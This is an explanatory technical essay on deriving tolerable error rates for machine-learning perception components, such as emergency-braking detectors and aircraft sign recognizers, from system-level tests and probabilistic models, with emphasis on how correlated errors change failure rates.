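# Using whole-system tests to set error thresholds for machine learning components

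## What a model's error rate leaves out

A machine learning component is a trained model, together with the processing attached to it, that works as part of a larger system such as a car, an aircraft or a clinic. Every component makes mistakes, but only some of them do harm. Engineers who want to use one have to decide how much error the larger system can tolerate. They can calculate this for some systems, but for many others they have no equations that turn a model's error rate into a rate of accidents. In those cases they run the complete system, count what goes wrong, and use the results to work out a limit on the model's error.

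### A car that brakes by itself

In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera films the road and a detector looks for obstacles. The detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a score. When it reports an obstacle, the car brakes without waiting for the driver. Almost all new light vehicles in the United States have some form of this system, but preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that the cars do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, proposed giving carmakers more time to meet a stricter standard in its press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

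Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) built a small working version for a simulated driving competition, described in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*. Ten times a second, an off-the-shelf detector processes the front-camera image and keeps every person or vehicle that scores above 0.5. Projection code then maps the bottom of each bounding box onto the ground to estimate its distance, and drops anything more than 1.3 m to either side of the planned path. The detector and projection code together are the component, and the rule for when to brake is part of the rest of the system.

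The component can miss an obstacle in the path or raise a false alarm when the path is clear. Its error rate is how often its output is wrong on a stated kind of input, with misses and false alarms counted separately. An early version of this car braked in 29 of 46 sampled runs in which nothing had gone wrong, mostly because of cars parked along the curb. The detector had found real cars, but when they were seen at an angle, the corners of their bounding boxes stuck out past the wheels, and the projection placed those corners in the lane. A benchmark score for the detector alone would not reflect that error.

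A system failure is an unacceptable result of how the whole car behaves, such as a collision that timely braking would have prevented or a hard stop on an empty road. *NHTSA* (2026), from the trucking publication Land Line, describes a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane.

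Engineers can run open-loop or closed-loop tests on such a car. An open-loop test uses recorded data, so the component's output can't change the images it receives next. Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned their braking rule this way, by replaying stored detections from 150 simulated drives. In a closed-loop test, the car responds to the component's output by slowing down, which changes the images that follow. The team also ran a closed-loop test on the same 150 scenes, and emergency braking cut the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11.

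However, other vehicles hit the braking car from behind more often, in 25 scenes of the first set of runs, up from 15. The replay could not have revealed this, because the car never actually slows in a replay. The simulator's scoring also doesn't treat a hit from behind as the car's fault. In the first set of runs, at-fault collisions fell from 35 to 12, but the total for both kinds fell only from 50 to 37. Even that gain may be overstated, because the team had tuned the braking on the same scenes it used for the test.

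### Two decisions under one name

"Setting a threshold" for this car can mean choosing either an acceptance threshold or a cut-off. The acceptance threshold is the highest component error rate at which the car may go into use. The cut-off is the score above which the detector reports an obstacle, 0.5 in this case. An engineer can change the cut-off by editing one number, but lowering a detector's error rate to meet the acceptance threshold may require collecting more data and retraining.

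A detector's cut-off is easy to confuse with its acceptance threshold because moving the cut-off changes both error rates. Lowering the cut-off makes the detector report fainter candidates, so it misses fewer obstacles but raises more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect. A miss rate quoted without a cut-off therefore means very little, because any detector can reach zero misses by reporting an obstacle in every image. An acceptance threshold has to limit both rates at once, and a detector passes if at least one cut-off keeps both within their limits.

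Settings further along in the system trade the same way. The published tuning runs of Hiratsuka and colleagues vary the geometry and the braking rule and leave the detector's score alone. The rule first works out how much room is left, *g*, and then the deceleration the car needs, *a*:

*g* = *d* − 2.5 m − (0.4 s × *c*)

*a* = *c*² / 2*g*

Here *d* is the gap to the obstacle, *c* is the closing speed, 2.5 m is a margin for stopping short and 0.4 s allows for delay. The car brakes when *a* exceeds a trigger value or *g* falls to zero. With the trigger at 2 m/s², the replay produced braking at least a second before impact in 31 of 41 recorded front collisions, and needless braking in 23 of 62 incident-free runs. The counts were 29 and 19 at 3 m/s², and 29 and 17 at 4 m/s². The team deployed the 3 m/s² trigger, although 4 m/s² matched it on the collisions and caused needless braking in two fewer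 runs. They remark that the competition's scoring rewards caution.

### One error rate, many failure rates

Suppose this car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The deceleration it needs to stop passes 3 m/s² when the gap falls to about 23 m. With the 0.4 s delay and the hardest braking the rule permits, 8 m/s², the car can still stop from about 10 m away. So the outcome depends on the component's output over roughly 13 m of road, which the car covers in 1.3 seconds, or thirteen camera images. A miss at 50 m doesn't affect the outcome, but if the component misses the obstacle in every image from 23 m down to 10 m, the car will hit it unless something else slows the car.

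Standard accuracy scores ignore how much each error matters to the car. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall (the share of real objects it finds) exactly as much as missing a car 10 m directly ahead. They took the errors that existing perception systems made on two public driving datasets and calculated the braking or steering that each error would have called for. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern. They chose those thresholds themselves, and they say that such calculations on recordings cannot replace closed-loop tests. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, most of a reported error rate can consist of errors that hardly matter to the car.

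An overall error rate also leaves out how errors vary with the kind of encounter. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulated trials of one braking monitor in two situations. When the vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts, about one in 1,900. When something crossed the car's path, it failed to brake in 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions. The pooled miss rate is 4.8%, which describes neither situation and would change with the mix of trials.

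A model's error rate also leaves out timing. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simulated crash scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program. It counted a collision as avoided if the detector found the pedestrian or cyclist in three consecutive images early enough for full braking to prevent the impact.

| What the car met | Images with a correct detection | Collisions avoided |
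|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stepping out from behind parked vehicles | 14% | 66% |
| Cyclist emerging from behind a wall | 5% | about 33% |
| Cyclist riding ahead in plain view | 89% | 100% |

The car avoided two thirds of the pedestrian collisions despite an 86% miss rate. Presumably many of the misses came while the parked vehicles still hid the pedestrian and the car still had time to brake. At higher speeds, the car must detect the pedestrian earlier. At 55 km/h in the same scenario, its camera did not pick up the pedestrian until it was too late for braking to help.

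A missed detection also does more damage the longer it lasts. In simulated highway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that when the car lost track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began emergency braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The losses were caused by deliberate attacks on a laser scanner, so the percentage is a poor guide to ordinary camera errors, but the same kind of delay can also happen without an attack. The competition car needs at least six detections within a second to estimate closing speed, and a missed detection resets the count. At ten images a second, a miss in one image delays the estimate by about 0.6 seconds.

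In the recordings from real roads that Kaul and colleagues examined, one tracking system reported a phantom obstacle about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds, and a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Errors that tend to occur together like this are called correlated errors, and they can make a car fail far more often than independent errors would. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, the car has five images in which to react, and one detection is enough to trigger braking. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the pedestrian in all five images once in 100,000 encounters (0.1⁵). If instead one pedestrian in ten is invisible to the detector in every image, this happens once in ten encounters.

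If the car brakes only after three detections in a row, a common precaution, independent misses prevent braking in about one encounter in eight, because a miss in the middle image is enough to rule out any run of three. Clustered misses still prevent it in one in ten. Across these examples, the same 10% miss rate has produced failure rates more than ten thousand times apart, and independent misses, which looked far safer without the precaution, are slightly worse with it.

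Designers accept that drawback because the rule suppresses false alarms, and they can partly offset it. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) describes a system that switches a warning on after several consecutive detections and off only after several consecutive images without a predicted collision, so a brief dropout does not cancel the warning. Designers can also change where they apply the detector. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared several ways of running the same detector on the same camera images, over 155 simulated routes with three random seeds each. The detector's published accuracy would have been the same for every version, but the version that chose where to run the detector by testing the planner with hypothetical objects had the fewest needless hard stops. It also missed the fewest necessary braking episodes, though that difference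 was statistically significant against only some of the alternatives.

For this reason the textbook chapter *Safety* advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to focus on what happens after a mistake. In an example it borrows from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst but raise the pressure at which it does, so the explosion is worse. A relief valve makes a thinner tank safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, applies similar reasoning to accuracy targets, which it describes as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. The acceptance threshold for a detector thus depends on the car as much as on the detector. The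 report also calls for much lower error rates where the harm would be more severe, so the threshold differs between situations.

### When there is no formula

The pedestrian arithmetic is a very small formal system model, a mathematical description of a system from which engineers can calculate its failure probability. Larger models are usually fault trees or Markov chains. The arithmetic worked because the braking rule was simple and the pattern of misses was given, but in real cars the rule is seldom simple and the pattern is seldom known.

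The planner is often the first difficulty in predicting harm from a model's error rate. In the competition car, a large neural network does the ordinary driving and emergency braking is only a backup, so a missed obstacle does harm only when the network also fails to slow down. Without the backup, the network's final plan called for no deceleration in 64% of front collisions. No equation predicts which obstacles the network will brake for. Human reactions are just as hard to put into an equation. A driver may brake before the car does, and the driver behind may not react in time to a needless stop.

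The environment is also hard to specify. The National Academies report asks how anyone would state formally that an image contains a car, and notes that systems on public roads will keep encountering things their designers never listed. Reflective clothing may be one example. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs toward an adult mannequin at night, at 40 km/h. When the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognize a person, neither the Honda CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in one of its 53 trials across all the clothing tested. According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary from IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran both sets of tests, the Honda had earlier earned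 an "advanced" rating for night performance in the standard test, where the mannequins wear black shirts and blue pants.

Where calculation fails, engineers can try to measure the response curve, which plots system failure probability against component error rate for one system version and one set of conditions. If *F*(*e*) is the probability of failure at error rate *e*, and *F*\* is the highest tolerable probability, the acceptance threshold is the error rate up to which *F*(*e*) stays at or below *F*\*. The shape of the curve matters as much as the threshold. Improving the detector does not make the car safer where the curve is flat. If the curve climbs steeply from zero, the builders need either a much better detector or a car that tolerates more detection errors. Misses and false alarms each need a curve, or a surface over both. These curves can shift easily. In the pedestrian example,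 changing the braking rule or how errors cluster greatly changes the failure probability, even with the miss rate fixed at 10%.

The National Academies report separates learner-centric evaluation, which assesses the model, from application-centric evaluation, which assesses the integrated system where it will operate. It finds gaps in both and calls the second "largely a green field", with little guidance in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on testing these components inside a system. It adds that general performance metrics are not usually enough to judge safety, and calls for research on metrics for particular scenarios and tasks. When NHTSA proposed its delay, it also asked the public for performance data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected stops.

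## Calculating tolerable error from a model of the system

For some real systems, the tolerable error is almost as easy to calculate as in the pedestrian example. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from a safety target for an aircraft system and derives how often a neural network may miss a sign in a single image. An engineer can do this calculation before anyone has trained the network, which isn't possible with a test. But the result depends on how the misses are assumed to be distributed over time, and a modest change in that assumption lowers the tolerable miss rate by more than a factor of ten.

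### A budget for missed signs

Pai's system detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. A forward-facing camera sends images to the network, which classifies each one as sign or no sign. If post-processing confirms a sign based on a run of these results, it triggers a cockpit alert. The network and post-processing together are the component. Pilots still have to look out for signs themselves, so the alert is a backup for a distracted crew, and its malfunction counts as a "minor" failure. Aviation guidance allows up to one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours.

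Engineers divide such an allowance among the parts of a system with a fault tree, which traces the failure they want to avoid down to the events that could cause it. The probabilities roughly add when any one of several causes is enough, and multiply when several independent causes must coincide. Here the alert can malfunction through a random hardware fault, a fault in the cockpit warning system or a fault in the braking controller, and the controller goes wrong if the component fails to confirm a sign. An earlier study of the same system gave missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so the share is halved to 2 in 10,000, which Pai keeps as the budget per taxi operation.

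By convention, aviation fault trees contain only hardware failures. Hardware breaks at random, whereas software, including a trained network, gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same input. Pai includes the network anyway because its inputs arrive at random, so it has a long-run frequency of wrong answers even though no single answer is random. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) defends probability targets for learned components on similar grounds. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also uses a fault tree to reach such targets, for underwater and ground robots, and weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in use. The weighting matters because a failure frequency holds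 only for one mix of inputs, and an airport with older signs would have a different mix.

### Six detections out of twelve

The component has twelve images in which to find each sign, a number calculated from the aircraft's motion. At its top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s, the aircraft covers 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². Detection can begin 85 m from the sign. That leaves about 19 m, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, enough time for twelve images at ten per second.

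The component confirms the sign if at least six of the twelve images contain a detection, in any order. It therefore fails when it misses the sign in seven or more. If every image has the same miss probability *p* and the misses are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of failure is

*F*(*p*) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7, 8, …, 12

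where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to place *i* misses among twelve images. At *p* = 0.1 this comes to 0.00005, a quarter of the budget. The budget runs out at about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which leaves some margin and amounts to a recall of at least 0.9.

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can thus satisfy a requirement of 2 failures in 10,000. This is mainly because of the confirmation rule, which engineers can change. By the same formula, requiring only five detections would raise the limit to about 0.17, and requiring seven would lower it to about 0.08. An easier rule would also confirm more signs that aren't there, but the calculation leaves out false alarms by assuming that nothing else on the airfield looks like a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this assumption makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

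### When misses come together

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show nearly the same scene. If low sun washes out the sign in one, it will probably do so in the next. Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the network has no memory or randomness of its own that would break up the correlation.

Suppose that each approach to a sign has its own miss rate, close to zero in good light and high in glare or when the paint has faded. Let that rate vary between approaches according to a beta distribution with parameters α = 0.9 and β = 8.1. The average is still 0.1, so a test on many unrelated images would give the same score as before. The correlation between misses on any two images from the same approach is 1/(α + β + 1), which is also 0.1. The number of misses per approach now follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the probability of seven or more is about 0.0081, roughly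 160 times the figure for independent misses and 40 times the budget.

Repeating the calculation at other miss rates gives the following failures per million signs, against a budget of 200:

| Miss rate per image | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 8,100 |
| 0.2 | 3,900 | 41,000 |

The columns give two response curves for the same system, which differ in both height and shape. With independent misses, halving the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces failures by a factor of a hundred. With correlated misses, the same improvement reduces them by a factor of less than four, and the component stays within budget only if the miss rate is below about 0.009. If misses are correlated, an engineer who assumed they were independent would accept a bad detector and overestimate how much a better one would reduce failures.

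The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative and was not measured on this network, but a much smaller correlation would also use up the whole budget. At a miss rate of 0.1, a correlation of about 0.011 is enough, and images a tenth of a second apart are surely more alike than that. A few signs that the network always misses would have the same effect. If it always misses one sign in 1,000, this adds only 0.001 to the average miss rate but exceeds the budget fivefold.

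Whether errors cluster depends on what causes them. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give the example of a car waiting to turn left that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position in several images, gets that vehicle's speed wrong and pulls out. They are willing to treat each error as independent if rain or snow disturbs the measurements, but the error recurs in every image if the vehicle's reflective surface causes it. They therefore want a separate formula for each cause to link single-image errors to dangerous sequences.

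*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this approach to a stopped car ahead. The vehicle's tracker, which remembers objects between images, drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each image has an independent 0.1 probability of a miss, the probability of missing the car in a given run of fourteen images is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. This number isn't believable, because the vehicle would encounter a car that its detector doesn't recognize at all long before such a coincidence occurred.

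Correct error rates for individual features are not enough if the errors tend to occur together. In a controlled test, *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) gave a robot's estimator the exact error rate for each feature of a scene, but let the errors occur together while the estimator treated them as independent. The estimator keeps a set of states the world might be in. This set still contained the true state, but only because it grew to as much as 4.6 times the size needed with the correct joint probabilities. The runway component cannot become more cautious in this way.

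### Specifying is not verifying

Pai defends the binomial model by arguing that it is used to specify requirements, not to verify them. Random misses fall between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong. The limits follow mathematically from the budget, so in Pai's view a component that meets them also meets the budget. Whether misses are independent would matter only during verification, for which Pai asks for realistic sequences with all their correlations.

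Half of this seems right. Pai's list of requirements includes the budget itself, which is that the component must fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. An engineer who checks that on complete sequences will catch any clustering, whatever model produced the other numbers. But meeting the limit of 0.1 per image doesn't guarantee meeting the budget. The correlated detector in the table meets that limit exactly and exceeds the budget 40-fold. Random behavior does lie between the best case and the worst, but real behavior can lie between random and the worst case.

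A network that missed exactly two images in every twelve would confirm every sign despite a miss rate of 0.17, so 0.1 is also not the minimum requirement that Pai takes it to be. The limit is a reasonable first target for the people who train the network, but meeting it is poor evidence that the alert will work.

Checking only the per-image limit may be no easier than counting failed confirmations over whole approaches. Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images to estimate the miss rate to within 0.012. Twelve images of one sign aren't independent, so the images would have to come from about that many separate approaches. A team that records so many approaches might as well keep all twelve images from each and count the failed confirmations. About 15,000 independent and representative approaches without a failure would support the budget directly, at 95% confidence,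 with no assumption about how misses cluster within an approach.

### From a target to a pass mark

Kläs and colleagues start with an existing target for the component and calculate how many misses a test may show. In their example, the probability that a traffic-sign recognizer overlooks a stop sign without warning the rest of the car must be at most 0.002. That rate would give 200 misses on 100,000 test images of stop signs, but they allow at most 148 so that they can be 99.99% confident that the true rate is within the target.

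They then charge the target for things that the test leaves out. The car may leave the area the recognizer was meant for, by crossing from Germany into France or by outlasting the current design of the sign. Nobody can test for everything outside that area, so they assume that the recognizer always fails there. If it operates there with probability 0.0005, the miss rate that the test must establish falls from 0.002 to

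(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

A monitor that catches mistakes during operation raises the allowance again, to 0.0021 if tests show that it catches at least 30% of the misses. Mistakes in the test labels have a larger effect. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which each wrong label hides a miss. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the original pass mark drops from 148 misses to 63, and if two in 1,000 are wrong, no recognizer could pass.

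This calculation is useful, and it shows that the quality of the test data can matter as much as the quality of the model. Some of its figures are less well supported than others. The probability of leaving the intended area rests partly on expert judgment, and the 0.002 is assumed. The pass mark also treats the 100,000 images as independent. A car sees the same stop sign in many images, so the miss rate per image does not directly give the probability of driving through an intersection without stopping.

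### Hours between collisions

Highway driving has no fixed window of twelve images, so Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, work with rates per hour. The initials stand for mean time between failures, here the average number of hours between collisions, which is the inverse of the collision rate. They reason that a perception error leads to a collision only if it coincides with a dangerous traffic situation. Treating the two as independent, they get

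collision rate = perception error rate × share of time in dangerous situations

An error counts only if it is a miss serious enough to change the car's braking decision and cause a severe or fatal injury. The share of time spent in dangerous situations comes from drone recordings of German highways. A situation is dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if it is slower and less than five seconds from contact. Cars were in such situations 31% of the time at 80–100 km/h, 18% at 100–130 km/h and 12% at higher speeds. Weighting these figures by how much cars drive at each speed gives an overall share of 0.199.

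From accident statistics, Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German highways have one severe accident about every 130,000 hours. To average 100,000 hours between severe accidents, an automated car could make at most 0.00005 serious misses per hour, and to do ten times better, at most 0.000005. Their stated limit, 0.00001 errors per hour, is a round figure between the two.

An error in the independence assumption would matter much less here than in the runway example. Serious misses may well be more common in dangerous traffic, for example when spray hides a braking truck. But even if every serious miss happened in a dangerous situation, the share would rise only from 0.199 to 1, making the limit five times stricter, compared with a factor of 160 for the runway.

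A problem with the method is that its result depends on how errors are counted. To demonstrate it, the researchers ran a research detector on 1.4 hours of laser-scanner recordings and found three serious misses, lasting 17 images in all. They treat each image as a new situation, which gives 12 errors per hour and a predicted collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would instead predict a collision about every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their model gives the same error rate for one miss of 500 images as for a hundred misses of five images each, although the rates would differ on the road.

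By either count, this detector is tens of thousands of times worse than the limit. The result is not an estimate for a commercial car, because the detector was a single academic model tested on recordings from other roads, and every missed vehicle was assumed to be standing still. But the limit would be hard to verify for any detector. A rate of 0.00005 per hour is one serious miss in 20,000 hours, and someone would have to label all those hours to find it. Collisions are too rare to observe, and the misses that the calculation substitutes for them are only five times more frequent.

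It also leaves out several factors. Oboril and colleagues assume that formal safety rules prevent planning errors. They ignore false alarms because, in their highway data, a phantom obstacle would have to persist for more than a second to cause a serious collision. The traffic situations also come from human driving, so an automated car that keeps a different distance from other vehicles would spend a different share of its time in danger.

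### A detector inside a Markov chain

A Markov chain represents the order of events, which a product of two rates does not. It consists of a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which depend only on the present state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) builds a Markov chain from a confusion matrix, the standard table that shows how often a classifier reports each class for each true class.

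The modeled car drives along a road of 65 cells toward a stretch of sidewalk, where there may be a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. It must stop just before the sidewalk if there is a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. At every step, the classifier outputs one of these three labels, and the controller treats this label as correct and changes the speed by at most one cell per step. The car's position, its speed and the label therefore determine its next move. The confusion matrix gives the probability of each label, and therefore of each move. The resulting model is a Markov chain, and software for checking such chains computes the probability that the car behaves as required.

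One case is simple enough to do by hand. The classifier recognizes a pedestrian with probability 10/15 and reports "object" with probability 2/15. A car that starts at ten cells per step has to slow down at every step to stop in time. Both of these answers make it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop at the end. The probability of success is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper misprints it as 0.895.)

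The chain draws a new answer at each step, as the binomial model does for each image, but here the assumption that answers are independent errs in the opposite direction. If the classifier kept its first answer for the whole approach, the car would stop for two out of three pedestrians. Clustering of answers helps here for the same reason that it slightly helped the car that brakes only after three detections in a row.

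The method is most useful for comparing types of error. Badithela and colleagues varied the balance between precision, the share of reported pedestrians that are real, and recall, the share of real pedestrians that are reported. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped more reliably for pedestrians but also stopped more often when none were there. Neither setting satisfied all the requirements. Anyone who has a confusion matrix for each cut-off could compare the cut-offs by computing the probabilities of missed and unnecessary stops.

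The scene in this example never changes, and the matrix is the same at every distance, although detectors do better up close. A follow-up paper, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), uses separate matrices for different distances, which made the whole-system results less pessimistic. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) similarly lets the probability of detection depend on where a hazard lies relative to a robot, and uses that probability to derive bounds on safe travel. Both papers still treat each error as independent of earlier ones.

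Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, make "detecting" and "missing" states of the Markov chain, so that a miss can last. But their model of the car is much simpler. Because it treats the car's motion as linear, they can prove that the car's average squared deviation from the desired state stays bounded, but they do not get a probability of collision.

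Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, include collisions in their model but simplify the driving. The car is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is moving fast or slow, whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They estimated how often cars move between the states from recordings of human drivers. The car may overlook a hazard, and an overlooked hazard may turn into an accident. If the car has a 0.001 probability of overlooking each hazard and no planning failures, the model gives a probability of 0.001 for a serious accident and 0.0012 for a minor one within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of nonstop driving. Both accident probabilities are about ten times smaller if the probability of overlooking each hazard is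 0.0001.

These totals are less informative than they look because some of the inputs are guesses. Popov and colleagues had no data on how often a hazard leads to an accident after the car detects it, whether on time or late, so they tried ranges of values to see which inputs mattered. Planning failures mattered most. With perfect perception and a planner failure rate of 0.00001, the probability of a serious accident rose to 0.012. But a planner's failure rate and the probability of overlooking a hazard are different quantities, and the ranking depends on the range they chose for each.

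The comparisons between driving conditions seem more useful. At the same probability of perception failure, mistakes in fast driving between intersections led to more serious accidents than mistakes in fast driving at intersections, so a developer would know where to improve the detector first. Popov and colleagues recommend the model for this kind of early work, including dividing a failure budget among subsystems. Once there is enough driving data to count accidents directly, they expect the count to give a more precise accident rate than the model.

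### When a calculation is enough

An engineer can trust a calculated threshold if they can write down every step from the component's output to the system's failure and have measured how errors cluster on the inputs the system will meet. The runway component meets the first condition, because its rule of six detections out of twelve is complete and fixed, and the network's output doesn't affect the next image until the alert goes off. It lacks a measured pattern of misses, but with enough recorded approaches, an engineer could replace the binomial distribution with the observed one and keep the rest of Pai's derivation.

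Without such data, the engineer can recalculate with the worst pattern that seems credible. If the system still meets its budget, the engineer can keep the threshold without knowing the actual pattern. The highway model meets its budget even with the worst credible link between errors and traffic, which makes the result five times worse. The runway limit fails this check because a correlation of 0.011 is enough to exceed the budget.

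Engineers have to rely on tests where their model lacks part of the path from component error to system failure, as with the competition car's neural planner and the drivers behind it. But tests need not replace the whole calculation. Salay and colleagues calculate the risk of each kind of crash by multiplying three factors: how often the hazardous scenario occurs, how often the component then produces a dangerous sequence of errors, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. Traffic data can supply the first factor, and tests of the detector can supply the second, provided they account for the different causes of error clustering. For the third, an engineer whose risk budget leaves enough room can assume that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. Otherwise, Salay and colleagues propose simulating the scenario with randomly injected errors and counting the crashes.

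## Comparing model scores with system performance

Before injecting any errors, developers of driving software often already have many models, each with a score on recorded data and results from driving in a simulator. If the models with better scores also drive better, the score is a quick guide to how the system will behave.

Most of this research concerns end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands or a planned path. Their error is usually the average difference, over a recording, between the network's output and the action of a human or expert driver in the same situation, because there are no misses or false alarms to count.

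### How a correlation study works

Researchers collect models that differ in quality, for example by training one network on varying amounts of data. They score each model in an open-loop test, then have it drive a fixed set of routes in a closed-loop test. They plot each model's open-loop score against its driving result.

A correlation coefficient summarizes the graph. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the models. Without ties, it equals

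ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on the score and its rank on driving. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Low error should go with good driving, so the correlation for a useful error measure is negative. Most papers drop the minus sign.

The correlation between model scores and system performance depends heavily on which models are compared. Almost any score separates very poor models from decent ones, so including some very poor models tends to produce a high correlation. Developers usually need to distinguish between good models, which is harder.

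### Similar errors, different driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car through a town, varying the training data, network depth and training procedure. Each closed-loop test consisted of 25 trips to a destination, in a town and weather that were not used in training. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39. Squaring this correlation shows that steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in completed trips.

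Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, and their steering looked similar on a graph apart from one large mistake in a turn. One network completed most of its trips, but the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A mistake that lasts a second hardly changes a prediction error averaged over hours of recording.

Absolute error did better, reaching 0.61, and a measure that counts only steering errors above a tenth of the expert's steering angle reached 0.64. Codevilla and colleagues also used the scores to choose among several settings, such as the amount of training data, as a developer would. Choosing by squared error found the best driver in 6 of 12 cases, and choosing by the count of relatively large errors found it in 10.

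The correlation of 0.39 probably understates the link between model scores and system performance somewhat. With 25 trips per test, a difference of two or three trips can be luck, and this noise weakens the correlation, as does leaving out the worse half of the models. But noise would not easily explain the network that crashed every time.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared scenarios instead of models. They added a third steering network to the two public ones from their earlier study and tested each in 90 simulated scenarios. In the open-loop test, a network passed a scenario if its average steering error was below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, it passed if the car stayed within about a meter of the lane's center.

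| Network | Passed open-loop | Of these, failed closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 |

Of the 194 passes on the open-loop test, which uses recorded data, 150 failed closed-loop. That is a failure rate of 77%, compared with 83% across all the closed-loop tests. Of the 76 open-loop failures, 74 also failed closed-loop, but because the overall failure rate was so high, this is only weak evidence that engineers can use recorded data to reject bad networks.

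Ul Haq and colleagues tried to calculate an acceptance threshold when they set the limit of 2.5°. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and worked out the error that would carry the car a meter off center in 2.7 seconds, their cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. They also searched for conditions, such as road shape or weather, under which the open-loop result could stand in for the closed-loop one, but no such rule was more than 71% accurate. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later replication with a better method found a closer relationship between the two results.

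### How small errors grow

In one of the scenarios where the two tests gave conflicting results, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the center of its lane. A car traveling at 10 m/s with its heading 1° off drifts sideways by about 17 cm every second and is a meter off center in less than six seconds. In a replay, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane, because the human driver was there, so the network repeats the same small error and its average error stays low.

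In a closed-loop test, the next image comes from 17 cm to the side. A good network steers back, but a poor one may steer worse than before because its training recordings contain few views from off center. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how errors compound in this way until the car leaves its route or crashes. The average error on a recording measures how often the network starts to drift, but not how well it recovers, which matters at least as much.

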